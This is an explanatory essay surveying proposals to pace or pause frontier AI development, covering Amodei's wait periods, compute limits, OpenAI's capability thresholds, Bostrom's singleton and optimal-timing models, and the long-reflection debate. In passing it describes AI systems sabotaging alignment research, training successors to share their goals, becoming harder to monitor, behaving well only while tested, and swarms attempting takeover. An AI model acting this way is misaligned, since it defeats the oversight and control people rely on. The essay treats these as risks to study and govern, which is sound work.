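According to the introduction to Fist's *Should we pace AI self improvement* (2026), the biggest question in the pacing debate is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. Amodei's fourth principle would curb that use directly. Anthropic's 14-day wait, which he calls an experiment, exempts safety and security work.

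Suppose a developer takes four months, or about 122 days, to produce each generation of models, and the newest model does all the work on the next. If the developer waits before putting each new model to work, every generation takes longer by the full length of the wait.

| Wait | Length of one generation | Increase | Time gained over six generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 122 days | – | – |
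| 14 days | 136 days | 11% | 84 days |
| 60 days | 182 days | 49% | 360 days |
| 90 days | 212 days | 74% | 540 days |

On these assumptions, the longer waits would gain roughly the year or more that Amodei wants. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) makes the same calculation for the 14-day wait. He supposes that Anthropic might lose control after six more generations, in which case the waits would gain 84 days in total, which he considers pitiful.

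Even these figures overstate the delay, because staff would keep using the previous model, running experiments and having ideas during the wait. If research during the wait proceeds at a fraction *r* of the speed it would have with the new model, a wait of *w* days delays the next generation by *w* × (1 − *r*) days. As an illustration, if *r* were 0.8, a 60-day wait would add 12 days per generation, or 72 days over six generations.

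A more elaborate model gives similar results. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by about 2 and 4 weeks respectively, if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. These are medians from the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, and he stresses that they are very uncertain. Even so, a wait of the length Amodei proposes would probably gain far less than a year. The rest of a year's delay would have to come from an agency lengthening the wait or officials blocking dangerous models, so the outcome depends more on their judgment than on the initial 60 or 90 days.

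The law would also need to define a new model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026). Those dates are 48 days apart, less than the proposed wait, so the November releases would have come too early if every release counted as a new model. If only newly pretrained models counted, developers could improve an old one many times without waiting.

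Anthropic decided to postpone pretraining by six weeks, which is longer than its 14-day wait. *'Beyond our control'* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Amodei called the postponement "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's modeling suggests that it would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers kept looking for better methods in the meantime.

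Outsiders cannot confirm that the delay took place because, as the skeptical blog Tech Trenches points out, only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start. The blog also notes that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October stock market filing. When Anthropic earlier floated a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think it was a genuine call to slow down. Amodei's request for evaluators and a binding law partly addresses such suspicions, since both would make it harder for Anthropic to cheat.

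Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If only the United States slowed down, it could therefore lose its entire lead before the desired year or two was up. Amodei supports tighter controls on chip exports, which might lengthen the lead, but Lifland concludes that an adequate delay would probably require an international agreement.

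### Stricter ways to pace American companies

The AI Futures Project thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. It published its first suggestions for the United States, which it labels tentative, in *How to pace the US frontier* in August 2026. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies must use all their compute to run existing models for customers, so they would still earn money but could not train anything. However, human researchers could still find more efficient methods, and companies might stockpile data for later training.

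A less severe rule would reserve perhaps 70 percent of a company's compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for improving capabilities. Regulators would struggle to tell the two kinds of research apart, so the group would make companies publish the results of their safety research and most of its code. A company that used its safety compute to improve capabilities would then be paying for research that its competitors could also use. But the publication requirement might discourage researchers from testing safety methods on the company's most advanced systems, because the company wants to keep the details of those systems secret. The group would therefore start with a safety share of about 5 percent and raise it if the arrangement worked.

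Another option resembles Amodei's wait but is much longer. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. If a new generation arrived every four months, the models they used would usually be two generations old. An AI system would also become capable of sabotaging research, or of training its successor to share its own goals, well before companies could use it for that work. The rule would have its largest effect if AI greatly speeds up research, so people who doubt that speedup would have less reason to object.

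The most ambitious option would cap each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, as estimated by independent assessors with access to the company. In the group's example, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover, and pacing reduces this to about 40 percent without giving up the American lead over China. That means a limit of about 1 percent per company per month, since three companies running that risk would reach a combined 40 percent in about 17 months. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. If the example is roughly right, even successful pacing within the United States would leave a risk that no other industry would be allowed to take.

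In August the group thought this system would be ideal if it were run well, because companies would slow down most when the danger was greatest. But it would require competent assessors who could resist pressure from the companies, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate such a risk. By December the group had concluded that limiting compute for AI research was a better first step. The group's objection to the earlier system also applies to Amodei's fifth principle, because officials would have to decide whether safety had improved enough to match a model's capabilities.

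Lifland would now pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious. The two countries would then negotiate a slowdown similar to Plan A, the proposal in *AI 2040*, or to MIRI's treaty. American companies would resume only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, also uses the name Plan A, for a scenario in which strong political will provides roughly a decade. Both versions would last far longer than a year or two, though neither requires researchers to wait until they have solved alignment with today's models.

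### OpenAI's limit on how far AI may exceed people

Hours after Amodei published his legislative principles, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) calls for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These could rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

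Amodei and MIRI see a slowdown as a way to give researchers time to solve alignment. Altman and Brockman would keep a limit even on a perfectly aligned AI, because people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. They say society must decide how far AI should eventually exceed human intelligence. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls this a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

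The two executives favor using perplexity, alongside other tests, to measure capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. It equals exp(−average of ln *p*), where *p* is the probability the model assigned to each word that actually came next. For example, if a model's probability for every correct word rises from one in ten to one in five, its perplexity falls from 10 to 5. Perplexity changes smoothly as models improve, which would help regulators set thresholds in advance.

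But perplexity does not measure danger. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* (2026) reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The article adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures. It also notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit would lie, who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Amodei would settle such questions by law, whereas OpenAI's statement relies on standards that developers share.

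The condition for passing the first threshold is more promising. It would concern monitorability, or whether people can still follow what a model is doing. OpenAI reports that its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Developers may be able to detect that a model's reasoning is getting harder to follow before they can prove that the model is dangerous, so a strict version of this condition might stop them in time.

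### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but speaks for himself, gives the most general defense of slowing down. In the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he argues that safety research takes time and that developers will fail if they don't have enough time before each new stage. In his view, someone who admits that this could happen but opposes all restraint is in effect planning for humanity to die in those cases. He expects AI systems to do much of the alignment research because human researchers are too few and too slow, but the AI systems would need time too.

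This does not show that anyone should stop today. Carlsmith mainly wants governments and companies to develop the ability to stop if they find strong evidence that they must, which he calls "building the brakes." A company could act alone by gaining a lead over its rivals and then "burning" it, using the months before they caught up for safety work. But the company would have to race to gain that lead, and its rivals might race too. Carlsmith therefore thinks governments should regulate all their companies together. He also thinks a company whose mistake could kill everyone should have to prove its safety at least as thoroughly as the operator of a nuclear plant.

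Rivals can have reason to slow down together, though people often assume that each would gain by racing whatever the other did. Carlsmith gives a numerical example. Suppose that extinction is 50 percent likely if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. Your country does better by racing if the rival races, but if the rival goes slowly, racing raises the risk of extinction from 10 to 50 percent.

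If extinction has a value of 0, a surviving world led by your country has a value of 1, and the world that follows a joint slowdown has a value of *s*, then racing against a slow rival is worth 0.5 × 1 and going slowly is worth 0.9 × *s*. Going slowly is better if *s* is more than about 0.56. So your country could consider the shared future considerably worse than its own supremacy and still have no reason to cheat.

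The example works only if both countries believe roughly these numbers. Carlsmith acknowledges that a leader who dismissed the risk would race regardless. He also warns that international restraint could concentrate power, give authoritarian states an advantage, or provoke a backlash, and that these harms might sometimes outweigh the benefits even if some risk of misalignment remained. He would continue technical research in any case, and disagrees with campaigners who want the AI safety community to put nearly all its effort into restraint.

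### Whether to slow down early or late

If time with capable models is more valuable, slowing down late seems better. The AI Futures Project argued for this in August. Limiting compute to a fixed share adds most of the time while capabilities are relatively low, but mistakes are more dangerous later, when AI systems can also help more with alignment and governance. A company that can give up only six months of its lead would prefer to use them working with the most capable models it can still control.

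An early pause could also use up political support. Karnofsky worried in 2023 that people might come to think its advocates had "cried wolf." If the pause covered only large training runs, chips and methods would keep improving, and developers might then advance much faster than usual when it ended. He seemed more concerned about whether a pause would last than about how early it started. He thought a pause by executive order that the next president would probably cancel would do more harm than good. He had a more favorable view of an American law against training runs larger than those behind the best existing models, even with weak enforcement at first, because it would show other countries that the danger was serious.

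The main argument against waiting is that nobody knows where the danger begins, which is also MIRI's argument for the halt it proposes. Häggström compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers per hour. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50, then decided, after reading about the 14-day wait, that 85 was closer. Either way, he thinks the driver should stop. Faster progress strengthens the argument. If a safety review takes three months and each generation takes four, the next model is almost ready by the time anyone has the results. A model capable enough to help greatly with alignment research may also be capable of sabotaging it.

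Amodei answers that tests and embedded evaluators would reveal warning signs, and the government could then block the model. This is plausible for dangers that appear gradually, as the decline in monitorability has. It is less plausible for a model that behaves well only while people are testing it. In that case, slowing down later would give researchers a better subject to study but less room for error.

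The case for waiting was also much stronger in 2023 than it was at the end of 2026. Amodei's warning about a swarm that could take over the internet covers March to September 2027. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but speaks for himself, warned in November that an out-of-control swarm might try to overthrow a government in 2027, and might succeed. If they are even roughly right, the period in which models are both useful to study and still controllable has already begun, and it may be short. Congress would need months to pass a law and set up an agency, so a slowdown that waited for better models could easily start after the period it was meant to prolong had ended.

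Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, offers a way to combine the two approaches. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down more sharply later. An early slowdown would then be useful even if researchers learned little from today's models, because companies and regulators would learn how to carry one out. Lifland sees a similar benefit in Anthropic's 14-day wait, even though it gains little time.

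The history of the debate gives some reason to doubt that early campaigns use up a fixed supply of political support. The 2023 letter failed to bring about a pause, yet three years later the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for limits themselves. The Business Times reports that large Democratic gains in the midterm elections and public concern about security and the economy have made safety legislation more likely. But the letter cost nobody any money. A pause that hurt investors or delayed medical advances might produce the backlash that Karnofsky and Carlsmith fear.

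Another disagreement is over whether AI systems should do the research. Mowshowitz, in *The Curve Bends You* (2026), calls having AI systems solve alignment close to the worst possible plan, because alignment is among the hardest subjects for an AI to get right and the AI's mistakes would compound. Carlsmith thinks making automated alignment researchers safe is well worth the effort. If Mowshowitz is right, more capable models would still be worth studying, but developers would gain much less by waiting for them before slowing down.

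## The case for a stable world order that could wait as long as needed

Supporters of a slowdown argue about how best to use a year or a decade before someone builds superintelligence, but some philosophers have asked what humanity could do with no deadline. They reason that once nobody can build dangerous AI, everyone can take as long as they like. Alignment researchers could give up on a failed theory and start again, and no developer would have to accept a doubtful safety argument just because a rival was three months behind.

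Success then depends on the world order continuing to stop people from building dangerous AI. Even a low yearly risk of failure adds up over a long wait. For a 90 percent chance of getting through 50 years without a disaster, the yearly risk would have to stay at about one in 500, and for 1,000 years, at about one in 10,000. An order that secure would probably need more power over states and companies than any international body has now, and its supporters disagree about how much more.

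### Bostrom's singleton

*What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), gives the most general concept of such an order. It defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

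The obvious example is a world government, which could be a democratic republic or a dictatorship. To hold back AI, it would need inspectors who could find hidden projects anywhere, including in the government's own laboratories. It would also have to survive coups and civil wars without losing control of the technology.

A treaty system would fit Bostrom's definition if its institutions could overrule and overpower any member, though he does not list treaties among his examples. Few treaties come close to giving their institutions that power. MIRI's draft treaty authorizes military strikes, but the American and Chinese vetoes would leave two decision-makers at the highest level, who would act as one only while they agreed.

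One of Bostrom's examples of a singleton is a moral code that tells people to give preferential treatment to others who follow it. Once enough people follow the code and can check on one another, everyone else gains by joining, so it could spread to the whole world without a central government. A singleton could also arise if all advanced cultures came to hold the same values for independent reasons. Either would be a demanding way to hold back AI, because a rule against building superintelligence could fail the first time a capable group broke it, whereas a rule against murder is useful even though some people break it. Followers of the code would have to catch violators before they finished building a superintelligence.

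A superintelligent machine could also be a singleton, and Bostrom imagines one that enforces a few background rules so discreetly that people hardly notice it. A machine singleton cannot give alignment researchers more time, because someone would have to align it first.

Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it could solve coordination problems that independent powers may not be able to, such as arms races and a destructive rush to colonize space. His main worry is that a bad singleton would ruin the whole civilization. When a single state adopts a disastrous system, its people can emigrate, its neighbors can overtake or invade it, and reformers can point to better societies abroad. A bad singleton would face none of these checks. A good one might preserve different societies within itself to reduce the danger.

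He thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, partly because human societies have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers into nation states and international organizations. He also wrote that surveillance and mind control might make one permanent, though this doesn't show that any real government would last that long. This is a problem for a long wait, because the technologies that would make the order secure enough for a thousand years would also make a tyrannical version very hard to remove.

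### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill want humanity to use a secure period for a long reflection. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord divides the future into three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, meaning that the risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of its potential "is low and stays low." It then spends the long reflection working out what it wants. It waits until afterwards to take bold steps that might permanently set its course, such as giving people radically different bodies.

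MacAskill argues for patience because people have often been confident and wrong about morality. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes at length an interview in which MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant and devoted to ethics but thought slavery was justified because it let some people live well. MacAskill expects that people today hold beliefs just as bad. He imagines perhaps 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable, which would be "absolutely nothing" for a civilization that might last billions of years.

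The economist Robin Hanson considers the idea absurd, partly because of its timescale. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) reproduces a list of suggested lengths. Ord wrote of "centuries (or more)," Greaves and colleagues suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years in a research agenda, Wei Dai gave thousands or millions, and MacAskill suggested perhaps a million.

Ord has since explained how he arrives at such numbers, in a comment on Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026). He would ideally allow thousands of years, because moral progress over the past three thousand was slow and he wants to give it time to continue. He treats millions of years as an upper limit because he calculates that a longer delay would lose humanity an appreciable fraction of its future. The largest figures therefore estimate how long humanity could wait without losing much of its future, rather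 than how long the thinking would take. They also leave out what people living through the wait would give up.

Ord guesses that humanity would be safer with only the binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. These rules need not cover taxes or borders. He does not want a singleton in Bostrom's full sense, because he worries that a single world government might turn totalitarian or lock in bad values. He seems to think minimal rules are achievable for AI, since he argues in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty on it between the United States and China are both possible.

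### Solving alignment and choosing values

A long wait could give researchers time to solve the technical problem of alignment, and give humanity as a whole time to decide which goals are worth pursuing. Solving the technical problem would not settle the choice of goals, because a ruler with a perfectly aligned superintelligence could use it to make slavery permanent as easily as to cure disease.

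The two purposes call for different world orders. An order that existed only to solve alignment would have to prevent superintelligence and whatever leads directly to it. It could dissolve once experts had good reason to trust their methods, perhaps after a few decades. An order that protected humanity's choice of values would also have to prevent other irreversible steps, such as a race to settle the galaxy. It might last much longer, because philosophers have argued about ethics for more than two thousand years without agreeing on how to recognize a correct answer.

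Ord says he envisaged the long reflection coming before superintelligence, and he thinks MacAskill did too. In his account, people would use narrower, safer tools, such as Wikipedia and theorem-proving software. MacAskill's description is harder to fit into this order, because in the interview he imagines a civilization with far more technological power and intelligence than ours. If AI had to supply that intelligence, researchers would need to solve much of the alignment problem before the reflection began.

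Dai thinks that neither technical alignment nor extra time for thought would be enough, because humans are unsafe. In his view, they are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, do not realize how bad they are, are easy to manipulate, and care a lot about status. He thinks they cannot be trusted to build or oversee powerful AI, and that an AI that faithfully adopted their values would adopt their faults too. He therefore proposes a "Long Self-Correction" in which humanity slowly repairs these flaws, though he admits this may fail. His main reason for hope is that humans have, somewhat mysteriously, made progress on them before.

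Ord replied that he saw this as part of the long reflection, but he and Dai disagree about what comes first. Ord would deal with the current dangers and then reflect. Dai doubts that humanity can be secure until it has largely corrected its flaws, since people who still have them might lock in a mistake or end the reflection early out of collective overconfidence. If Dai is right, the people running the world order would have the same flaws that it was meant to give humanity time to correct.

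Another commenter on Dai's essay offered a less hopeful explanation of past moral progress, which is that technology has made it easier to be decent. A rich person no longer gains much from owning slaves, and video has made public cruelty more damaging to a person's reputation. If this explains much of past progress, centuries with little technological change might bring little moral progress either. This explanation is a conjecture, as is the assumption that moral progress would continue.

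### MIRI's stable period

MIRI once hoped to use AI to reach a secure period. Its 2017 strategy distinguished an "acute risk period," in which someone might soon destroy the world with AI, from a later "stable period," in which nobody could. In a 2022 online discussion, a defender of this strategy explained it by separating two levels of alignment.

The lower level would let people safely give a powerful AI one limited task. The standard example is to put two strawberries that are identical down to their cells on a plate, which is far beyond present technology but requires little knowledge of ethics. The higher level would have an AI carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition," Yudkowsky's term for roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Developers would reach the lower level first and have their AI stop everyone else from building a dangerous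 system. They could then take their time reaching the higher level.

To illustrate how drastic the intervention would have to be, Yudkowsky described tiny self-replicating machines that melt the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He did not mean it as an actual plan. For any such intervention, developers would need an AI that was very capable and aligned well enough to carry it out, so the stable period would come too late to help with the first and most urgent part of alignment. Under the treaty MIRI later proposed, governments would stop the technology themselves.

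The defender considered the stable period very similar to the long reflection but thought Ord and MacAskill's timescales were far too long. Emulations (computer simulations of human brains) might finish the entire reflection in a few calendar years because they could run much faster than people. At a thousand times human speed, they would do 5,000 years of thinking in five years. The defender also expected AI to help, which might reduce the thinking needed from millennia to decades or centuries.

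Stocker considers a similar shortcut, which is to do the thinking on a planet-sized computer. By one estimate, such a computer could perform 10⁴² computations every second, while all human thinking to date amounts to about 10³⁶. He points out that humanity would first have to build the computer and could make an irreversible mistake on the way. Emulations have the same problem, because they would change the world about as much as the technologies that a long reflection is meant to examine. Speed would also help less if people partly discover what they value by living with the consequences of their choices, as several of Dai's commenters believe.

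Another participant in the 2022 discussion doubted that such a period would be stable. This participant argued that restrictions on GPUs would not work forever, because people can compute in other ways, and that the few people with a powerful AI would be tempted to use it for purposes other than preventing disaster and would become a kind of world government. The participant wanted researchers to work directly on the higher level of alignment and expected them to succeed fairly soon or not at all. The defender also distrusted anyone who would give in to such temptations, but replied that preventing disaster would let humanity wait without forcing it to. That is a good answer if the people in charge are willing to give up their power when the waiting should end.

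### Assadi's argument about competition

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, written at the Center for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi argues that leaving states and companies to compete would not necessarily preserve humanity's freedom to choose. He describes what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

His main historical example is farming. Farmers could get more food from an area of land than hunter-gatherers, so they had larger populations and tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were sicker and more malnourished than the hunter-gatherers before them, but no group could reverse the change alone. The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter described similar pressure on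 AI companies.

Assadi sees three ways to escape such pressure:

- A world government could ban a practice that gives its users an advantage.
- States could coordinate so strongly that they prevented the practice without a common government.
- Defense could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors.

The first two overlap. For example, Assadi is unsure whether the United States was one state or many between 1781 and 1789, when the former colonies had a weak central government under the Articles of Confederation. His best example of coordination without a government is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s, its members limited the number of licenses, drew lots for numbered fishing spots, moved along by one spot each day and did the monitoring themselves. But a fisher in the wrong place is easy to see, while a state can hide chips or alter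 the inspectors' equipment. In a 2015 contest to write innocent-looking but deceptive software for checking that a state was dismantling real nuclear weapons, the winning program let an object with very little nuclear material pass as a weapon.

A defensive advantage would be the least intrusive solution. It protected some islanders in the Indian Ocean from farmers until sailors could reach them. A community with such an advantage could refuse to build superintelligence without persuading anyone else to refuse. But its defenses would have to withstand a hostile superintelligence built by someone else, so this solution looks much less promising for AI than for most other technologies.

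Assadi turns the argument into a lower limit on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi does not estimate these probabilities. If they were, for illustration, 70, 60 and 70 percent, the result would be at least 29 percent. A 20 percent chance of earlier extinction or AI takeover would reduce it to about 24 percent. To put the lower limit below 1 percent, someone would need to be very confident that one of the three conditions would arise, or fairly confident about all of them. If all three were equally likely, each would need about a 79 percent chance of arising if the earlier ones had not.

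The formula assumes that competition will win unless one of the conditions holds. Recent history may seem to contradict this. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, even though it is generally safer and using more of it could benefit their economies. Assadi replies that modern societies are unusually rich, and that technology changes before competition can weed out practices that do badly. Both may be temporary. If technology changed more slowly during a long wait, competition would have more time to weed out those practices. A century without new frontier models, but with the same rivalry between states, might leave humanity with less control over its future.

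The argument supports strong coordination more than it supports a singleton. Assadi leaves open whether an unplanned future would be bad, and adds that efforts to prevent one may fail or create serious risks of their own. A world government would make deliberate choice possible, but its leaders might choose badly.

### Hanson's objections and the replies

Hanson thinks that a long reflection would require far more control than Ord admits. People's small choices tend to move together, and within a few decades they can add up to changes that are extremely hard for a society to reverse. For example, cities came to be built around the car without anyone voting for it. Hanson argues that preventing all changes of this kind for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. An institution that could do it would in effect be a world government.

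He also expects the wait to change the people who are waiting. They would grow up in a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to see it as proper and even ideal. The pressure to conform could come from habit alone, without any official punishing dissent. Humanity would then be judging the alternatives with attitudes that the reflection itself had produced. (Hanson's wider concerns about cultural drift are a different argument.)

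Those attitudes would make the reflection hard to end. If ending it required a strong consensus, any small group could veto a proposal to do so, and Hanson sees a real possibility that the regime would continue forever. MIRI's proposed halt has a milder version of this problem, because the United States and China would each hold a veto.

In an earlier essay that Hanson drew on, Stocker adds that humanity might have to make irreversible choices before it begins to reflect on them. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war might take a world government, but whether to have one is the kind of question the reflection is meant to answer. Stocker also doubts that 500 generations would keep sacrificing their own interests for distant descendants. A group that expected a large reward for settling the galaxy first would have reason to break the agreement, and others who foresaw this would have reason to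 move even sooner. Preventing this might require authoritarian institutions.

Ord calls Hanson's target a "straw man," saying that neither he nor MacAskill ever proposed banning all new technologies and choices until the reflection was over. They would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until people had judged the risk to be low or unavoidable. *The Precipice* supports him, since it recommends being confident before each "bold and potentially irreversible action" rather than keeping society static. But Hanson's reading had some basis, because MacAskill spoke of keeping as many options open as possible.

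Ord's reply answers much of the objection about power. Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few limited areas for limited times, and a ban on superintelligence for as long as alignment research takes could be such a case. But if ordinary change continues, it may gradually remove some of the options that the reflection was supposed to preserve. Other defenders have suggested allowing any change that people could reverse in principle. This doesn't solve the problem, because almost anything short of extinction is reversible with enough effort. A narrower ban answers Hanson better but gives less protection to humanity's choice of values.

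Ord also wants to avoid a formal structure for the reflection, partly because such a structure could trap humanity in a mistake. He expects traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. He may be right about many mistakes, but a society that had grown attached to its caution would not see it as a trap. Someone would still have to decide when to lift the ban on superintelligence. An automatic end date would prevent an endless wait but might come too soon, which is why MIRI's halt has none.

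Some of Hanson's critics think he overstates how unnatural a slow-changing society would be, since most people in history lived in one and many still oppose change. This makes a long reflection seem easier to sustain, but it also makes Hanson's fear that the reflection would never end more plausible. Others reply that an endless reflection would at least be better than extinction, or than a future where competition had destroyed most of what people care about.

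The last comparison depends on values that people disagree about. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a fiercely competitive economy of emulated human minds, which some of his readers find horrifying. In an online exchange about his critique, he said he would prefer that world, without any restrictions, to a long reflection that lasted forever. For someone who agrees with him, even a small chance of waiting forever is a serious drawback.

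## The case that waiting costs more than it gains

Hanson's fear of an endless wait is part of a wider case against delay. Even if a pause went as planned, people would go on dying of diseases that advanced AI might have cured, and a war or a pandemic could strike in the meantime. If it went badly, capabilities might jump when it ended, or it might never end. These arguments don't depend on alignment being easy, and someone who sees a considerable risk of extinction from AI may still think a long delay would do more harm than good.

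### The cosmic cost of delay

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) describes the largest possible loss from waiting. With very advanced technology, the accessible part of the universe could support an enormous number of happy lives. Each year that humanity delays developing that technology and settling space, some of those lives never happen. A utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible no matter whose it is, might conclude that humanity should hurry.

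Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion because a delay loses only a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If, for example, the good future would last a billion years and every year would be equally valuable, a year's delay would lose a billionth of the total value. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain a hundredth of it, which would be worth a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom therefore argued that utilitarians should make technological development as safe as possible rather than as fast as possible.

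This argument helps supporters of a long reflection more than their critics. If all that matters is total well-being over billions of years, 10,000 years of debate would reduce that total very little. To justify hurrying, a critic has to show that waiting makes the good future less likely to arrive, or give special weight to the people who would die before it came.

### People who would die during the wait

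More than twenty years later, Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considered only the interests of people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom observes that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it. He compares the choice to that of a patient with a fatal heart condition deciding whether and when to have a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

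His first calculation compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07 percent a year, and if medicine could keep everyone at that rate, people would live about another 1,400 years. Building superintelligence then raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. That holds for any risk below 97 percent.

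The 97 percent limit depends heavily on the medical assumption. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 percent. Bostrom has also said that the calculation is about life expectancy and does not show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable.

The more useful question is when to build it, because research might make it safer in the meantime. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). Let *p*₀ be the risk of catastrophe if developers launched it today, and *k* the rate at which research reduces that risk. If they launch after *t* years, a person's expected remaining years are:

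E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*kt*)) / *m*₁

The first part counts the years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see it by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that would follow. The best time to launch is:

*t*\* = (1/*k*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *k*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, any wait shortens life expectancy. The table shows some of the results.

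| Yearly fall in risk from research | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 31.4 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The 14.3 years in the top right cell of Bostrom's table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is a misprint. A commenter on the online version found the error by recalculating the figure.

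Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. People have less reason to hurry toward a very long life if they value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, and more reason if life after superintelligence would be twice as good as life now. They are also more cautious if an extra decade would matter less to them once they expected to live for centuries. With all three changes, and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 1.1 years if the initial risk is 20 percent and 8.4 years if it is 50 percent. Developers would still launch with a risk of about 18 percent in the first case and 21 percent in the second.

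He concludes that the best delays are usually modest, but some of his results are very sensitive to the assumptions. If the initial risk is 50 percent and research reduces it by only 1 percent a year, developers in the basic model should launch at once. With the 3 percent discount, they should wait 29 years. If life afterwards would also be twice as good, the answer returns to launching at once. Nobody has measured how much better life would be, so a government could not safely rely on any of these answers.

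### Why Bostrom favors a late pause

A more elaborate version drops the assumption that research reduces risk at a steady rate. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once developers have a system ready to launch, because researchers can then study that system and use it to help them. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for the following five years, and 2 percent a year after that.

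The first two stages together cut the risk nearly in half in 1.3 years. If the system is available now with a 50 percent risk, the best pause in this scenario lasts those 1.3 years and leaves a risk of about 26 percent. If the system is still five years away, developers should first try to build it sooner so that they reach the productive stage earlier. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that developers should build the system quickly and pause once they have it.

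He also adds safety tests, so the length of the pause depends on their results. A system fails a test with a probability equal to its actual risk, so one with a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe passes nine times out of ten. Such tests can identify a very risky system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. In the scenario above, if developers did not know the initial risk, testing would lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent.

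This conclusion resembles Amodei's preference for slowing down once models are capable enough to study, but Bostrom would have developers go faster until then. His argument assumes that the most productive alignment research has to wait for the final system, and its assumed rates of progress do not come from data. If researchers could make the same progress on weaker models, there would be much less reason to rush toward the dangerous system.

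### What counting only the living leaves out

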